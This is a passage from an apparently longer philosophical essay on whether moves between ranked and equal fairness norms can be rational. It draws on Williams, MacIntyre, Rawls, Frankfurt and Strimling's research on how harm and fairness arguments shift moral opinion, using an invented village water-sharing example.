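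Opponents of slavery appealed to their audience's existing loyalties and to its imagination. Ottobah Cugoano, whom slavers had kidnapped as a child, argued in 1787 from the Bible, whose authority many slave owners accepted. He pointed out that in the Bible, everyone descends from Noah and people are told to love their neighbours as themselves. In 1845, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, described its beatings and murders, which made it harder for readers to imagine slavery as the benevolent institution its defenders claimed it was.

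Only a person with no motive at all that counts against rank would have no reason to give it up. Williams says that when people seem not to care about their own needs, we can seldom be sure that they have no motive to meet them. Similarly, we can probably seldom be sure that people who believe in rank have no motive that counts against it. Some members of the village, the later families, also already have a motive to question the rule. So Williams's argument allows people to give up a basic principle, provided that something else they care about leads them to do it.

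Alasdair MacIntyre explains how a whole tradition might change for good reasons in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He denies that anyone can judge between traditions from a neutral standpoint. But each tradition has problems it tries to solve and standards for what counts as solving them. If it keeps failing, its members may learn a rival tradition from the inside, almost like a second native language. They may find that the rival solves their problem and explains why their own tradition couldn't. Their own standards then require them to admit that the rival is better in this respect. MacIntyre's main example is Thomas Aquinas, who in the thirteenth century used Aristotle's philosophy to answer questions the Christian tradition of Augustine had left unresolved.

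Suppose the ranked village has always defended rank as a way to keep the peace, yet its families fight over the gates every dry summer. People from the equal village might explain that families with small shares have little to lose by fighting. The ranked village would then have a reason to change based on its own concern for peace, as Williams requires. But the equal village could also have a reason to change, since it wants to stop wasting water and the ranked village may know how to run a channel.

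MacIntyre's account depends on people recognising their tradition's failures. If the founding families decide what the village discusses, they may blame the fights on the later families' bad character, and then nobody will count the fights as evidence against rank.

### Are the two directions on a par?

A change towards rank may deserve more suspicion than a change towards equality, because those who gain from rank can often control what everyone else learns. Williams proposes a "critical theory principle", which holds that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. If the founding families run the school and punish anyone who questions their share, the later families' agreement is no sign that the rule is justified. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) quotes a passage in which Williams adds that people who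 discover they believe a moral claim only because of somebody's power have no reason to go on believing it.

Williams admits it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, puts Williams's test as a question: would people still accept their rulers if nobody could force them to? Aytac objects that power can affect beliefs without coercing the people who hold them. Someone might accept a government because its power over others is part of how they see themselves. A poor cousin of the founding families might get no extra water and still be proud to belong to the village's leading clan. The cousin's belief in rank depends on the founders' power, but they didn't force the cousin to hold it. Aytac thinks Williams's principle wrongly treats such cases as domination.

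The principle also applies to some egalitarian norms. A communist government that teaches equality in school and jails its critics can't cite its citizens' agreement as support. Foragers who mock or kill would-be chiefs are also using power to keep people equal. But when nearly everyone living under a norm helps enforce it, it is less likely that a few people have persuaded the rest to accept a bad deal.

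Williams compares judging old societies by modern standards to imagining oneself as Kant at the court of King Arthur, and he doesn't claim that every past hierarchy was illegitimate. But he thinks people in our world have now asked what justifies hierarchies, that a hierarchy's existence can't be the answer, and that many of the old justifications now look like myths. People who recognize a justification as a myth can hardly decide to believe it again because it was useful, so good reasons may lead a society away from hierarchy more easily than back towards it.

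Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest another difference in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that humans evolved a flexible moral psychology, in which people give outsiders little weight when they detect threats such as disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, but can extend their concern more widely in safer conditions. Leaders can make people less inclusive by describing harmless outsiders as dangerous, so a society that becomes more exclusive may often be responding to a false alarm. Rawls also excluded judgments that people make when frightened.

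But some threats are real, and a village in a severe drought may have good reason to look after its own children first. Safety could also make people generous without giving them a reason to be. Buchanan and Powell's theory is mainly about who counts morally, rather than how to divide things among those who do. For example, a village could share water equally among its families and give none to strangers.

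In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues against favouring equality. He thinks it matters whether everyone has enough, but that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter that some people had more. He imagines ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units exist. If they shared the units equally, each would get four and all would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. He also thinks that comparing ourselves with others distracts us from working out what we need.

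If two hours of water are enough for a family's crops, Frankfurt would see nothing wrong with the amounts in the ranked village. But giving every family two hours would use only 40 of the 60 hours, and the founding families get all of the other 20. Many people would still want to know why.

Rawls's difference principle is a more demanding defence of unequal shares, allowing them only when they most benefit the people who have least. Suppose too few people will train as surgeons for ordinary pay, but enough would for three times as much. The higher pay is then fair under this principle, because even the poorest need surgeons. The plan for two wardens improves on equal shares in the same way, because it raises the smallest share of water from 2.25 hours to 2.89, while the founding families' plan lowers it to two.

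Cohen objected that talented people could take advantage of this principle. If a warden would do the job for three hours of water but holds out for four, the extra hour is necessary only because the warden insists on it. The other villagers may have good reason to grant the extra hour, but that doesn't make the demand fair.

Frankfurt and Rawls show that a society can have good reasons to move from equal to unequal shares. Neither gives it a reason to treat some members as inferior, and Rawls would also require that everyone have a fair chance to become a warden. The case for treating moves away from equality differently from moves toward it is therefore much stronger for equal standing than for equal shares.

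### Do arguments change what people think?

A rational change requires people to respond to reasons, and there is some doubt about how often they do. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe research showing that the more people see an attitude as a moral matter, the less persuasive arguments or group pressure change it. Yet Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues point out that American opinion has shifted a great deal on gay rights while barely moving on abortion rights.

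Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* summarises an explanation of how moral opinions change, which Pontus Strimling and his colleagues proposed in 2019. Arguments about harm and fairness appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. An opinion should therefore spread if harm and fairness arguments favour it. Support for same-sex marriage should grow quickly because its supporters appeal to fairness, while its opponents appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia should change more slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

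To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that half of 1,000 liberals and half of 1,000 conservatives support same-sex marriage, and that everyone hears an argument from one person chosen at random. Arguments in favour persuade 20% of the opponents who hear them. Arguments against persuade 20% of conservative supporters but only 10% of liberal ones.

1. Of the 500 liberal opponents, 250 hear an argument in favour and 50 change their minds.
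2. Of the 500 liberal supporters, 250 hear an argument against and 25 change their minds. Liberal support therefore rises by 25.
3. Among conservatives, 50 switch each way, so their support stays the same.
4. In the next round, slightly more than half of all the arguments people hear are in favour, so two or three more conservatives switch to supporting same-sex marriage than switch away.

Conservatives therefore follow liberals, even though they find both kinds of argument equally persuasive. The 2019 study tested the theory on 74 moral issues using 44 years of American polls. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, report that the balance of harm and fairness arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed. Arguments about authority, loyalty and purity explained little of it.

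Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using surveys that began in the 1980s. They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side of an issue. From the answers, they calculated how strongly arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favoured one side. This measure correlated with the speed and direction of change at 0.63 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83) and accounted for about 40% of the variation. The Greek and American ratings agreed almost perfectly. Norms changed faster in societies that relied more on these arguments.

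These results have important limits as evidence about fairness norms. None of the 33 issues is about how people should divide something, and the researchers' list of fairness arguments includes "we should not treat people differently", which defenders of merit pay would reject. The evidence is mixed on questions closer to equal standing. Support for traditional gender roles fell, as the theory predicts, but support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens also fell, when the theory predicts a rise. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more worried about the consequences of immigration as it increased.

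Changes in opinion may also have affected which arguments people associate with each opinion. The researchers measured these associations after most of the changes had happened. Someone who has lived through a long campaign for gay rights may connect the issue with fairness because the campaign succeeded. Growing wealth and security might also make people care more about individual rights, as the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued. Strimling and colleagues discuss his theory, but they know of no attempt to use it to explain why opinion changes faster on some issues than on others.

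A forecast is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the theory after seeing the result. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published their predictions before the release of a national survey. The survey covered 60 of the opinions in their predictions, and they got the direction of change right for 68% of these, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But their predictions explained only 13% of the variation in the size of the changes.

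After the researchers removed 14 items connected with the protests over George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol, the predictions improved, getting 76% of directions right and explaining 39% of the variation. The researchers decided to remove these items after seeing the data, so the improved results are weaker evidence. The survey had also moved online during the pandemic, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%, which could make opinions appear to change when only the sample had.

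### Being persuaded and having a reason

An experiment can show whether arguments cause the change. Jansson and Strimling asked Americans for their views on nine issues, including same-sex marriage, military spending and universal healthcare. About a week later, participants read short arguments for one side of each issue, or no arguments, and gave their views again. The table shows how far, on average, the 375 people in the final sample moved towards the side the arguments supported, on a scale from −100 to 100.

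| | No argument | Loyalty, authority or purity | Harm or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Harm and fairness arguments moved both liberals and conservatives about nine points more on a 200-point scale than no argument did, while the other arguments moved only conservatives. The effect is modest, though a few sentences of argument are unlikely to do much more. The participants were all American, and Jansson and Strimling didn't test whether the changes lasted.

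Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions, but found little such pattern among conservatives. This fits the theory, but people outside the laboratory choose whom they talk to, and liberals with strong opinions may simply enjoy discussing them more.

The theory's best-known example, American support for same-sex marriage, has recently started to decline. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 65% by May 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 55% to 37% in about four years, while Democrats' support stayed at 87%. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes.

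The arguments for and against same-sex marriage had hardly changed, so something else must explain most of the decline. Strimling and colleagues expect events to matter more than arguments over periods of a few years, so the theory could still hold if support starts rising again. But its model assumes that people meet at random. If Republicans hear mostly from other Republicans and from their party's leaders, liberal opinion will have little influence on them.

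Even when an argument changes someone's mind, the change may not be rational. In the experiment, one argument for universal healthcare claimed that uninsured people spread America's most infectious diseases and that universal coverage would purify the country of them. A conservative persuaded by this might change their mind again after checking the claim. Someone persuaded by reading that everyone should have access to doctors may have noticed something they already cared about, which is how Williams thinks reasons work.

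Researchers could separate these cases by telling participants afterwards which argument had changed their minds and showing them the strongest objection to it. Participants who still held their new view would come close to endorsing it while knowing how they came to hold it. The same test would work on a villager who had just voted to change the water rule.
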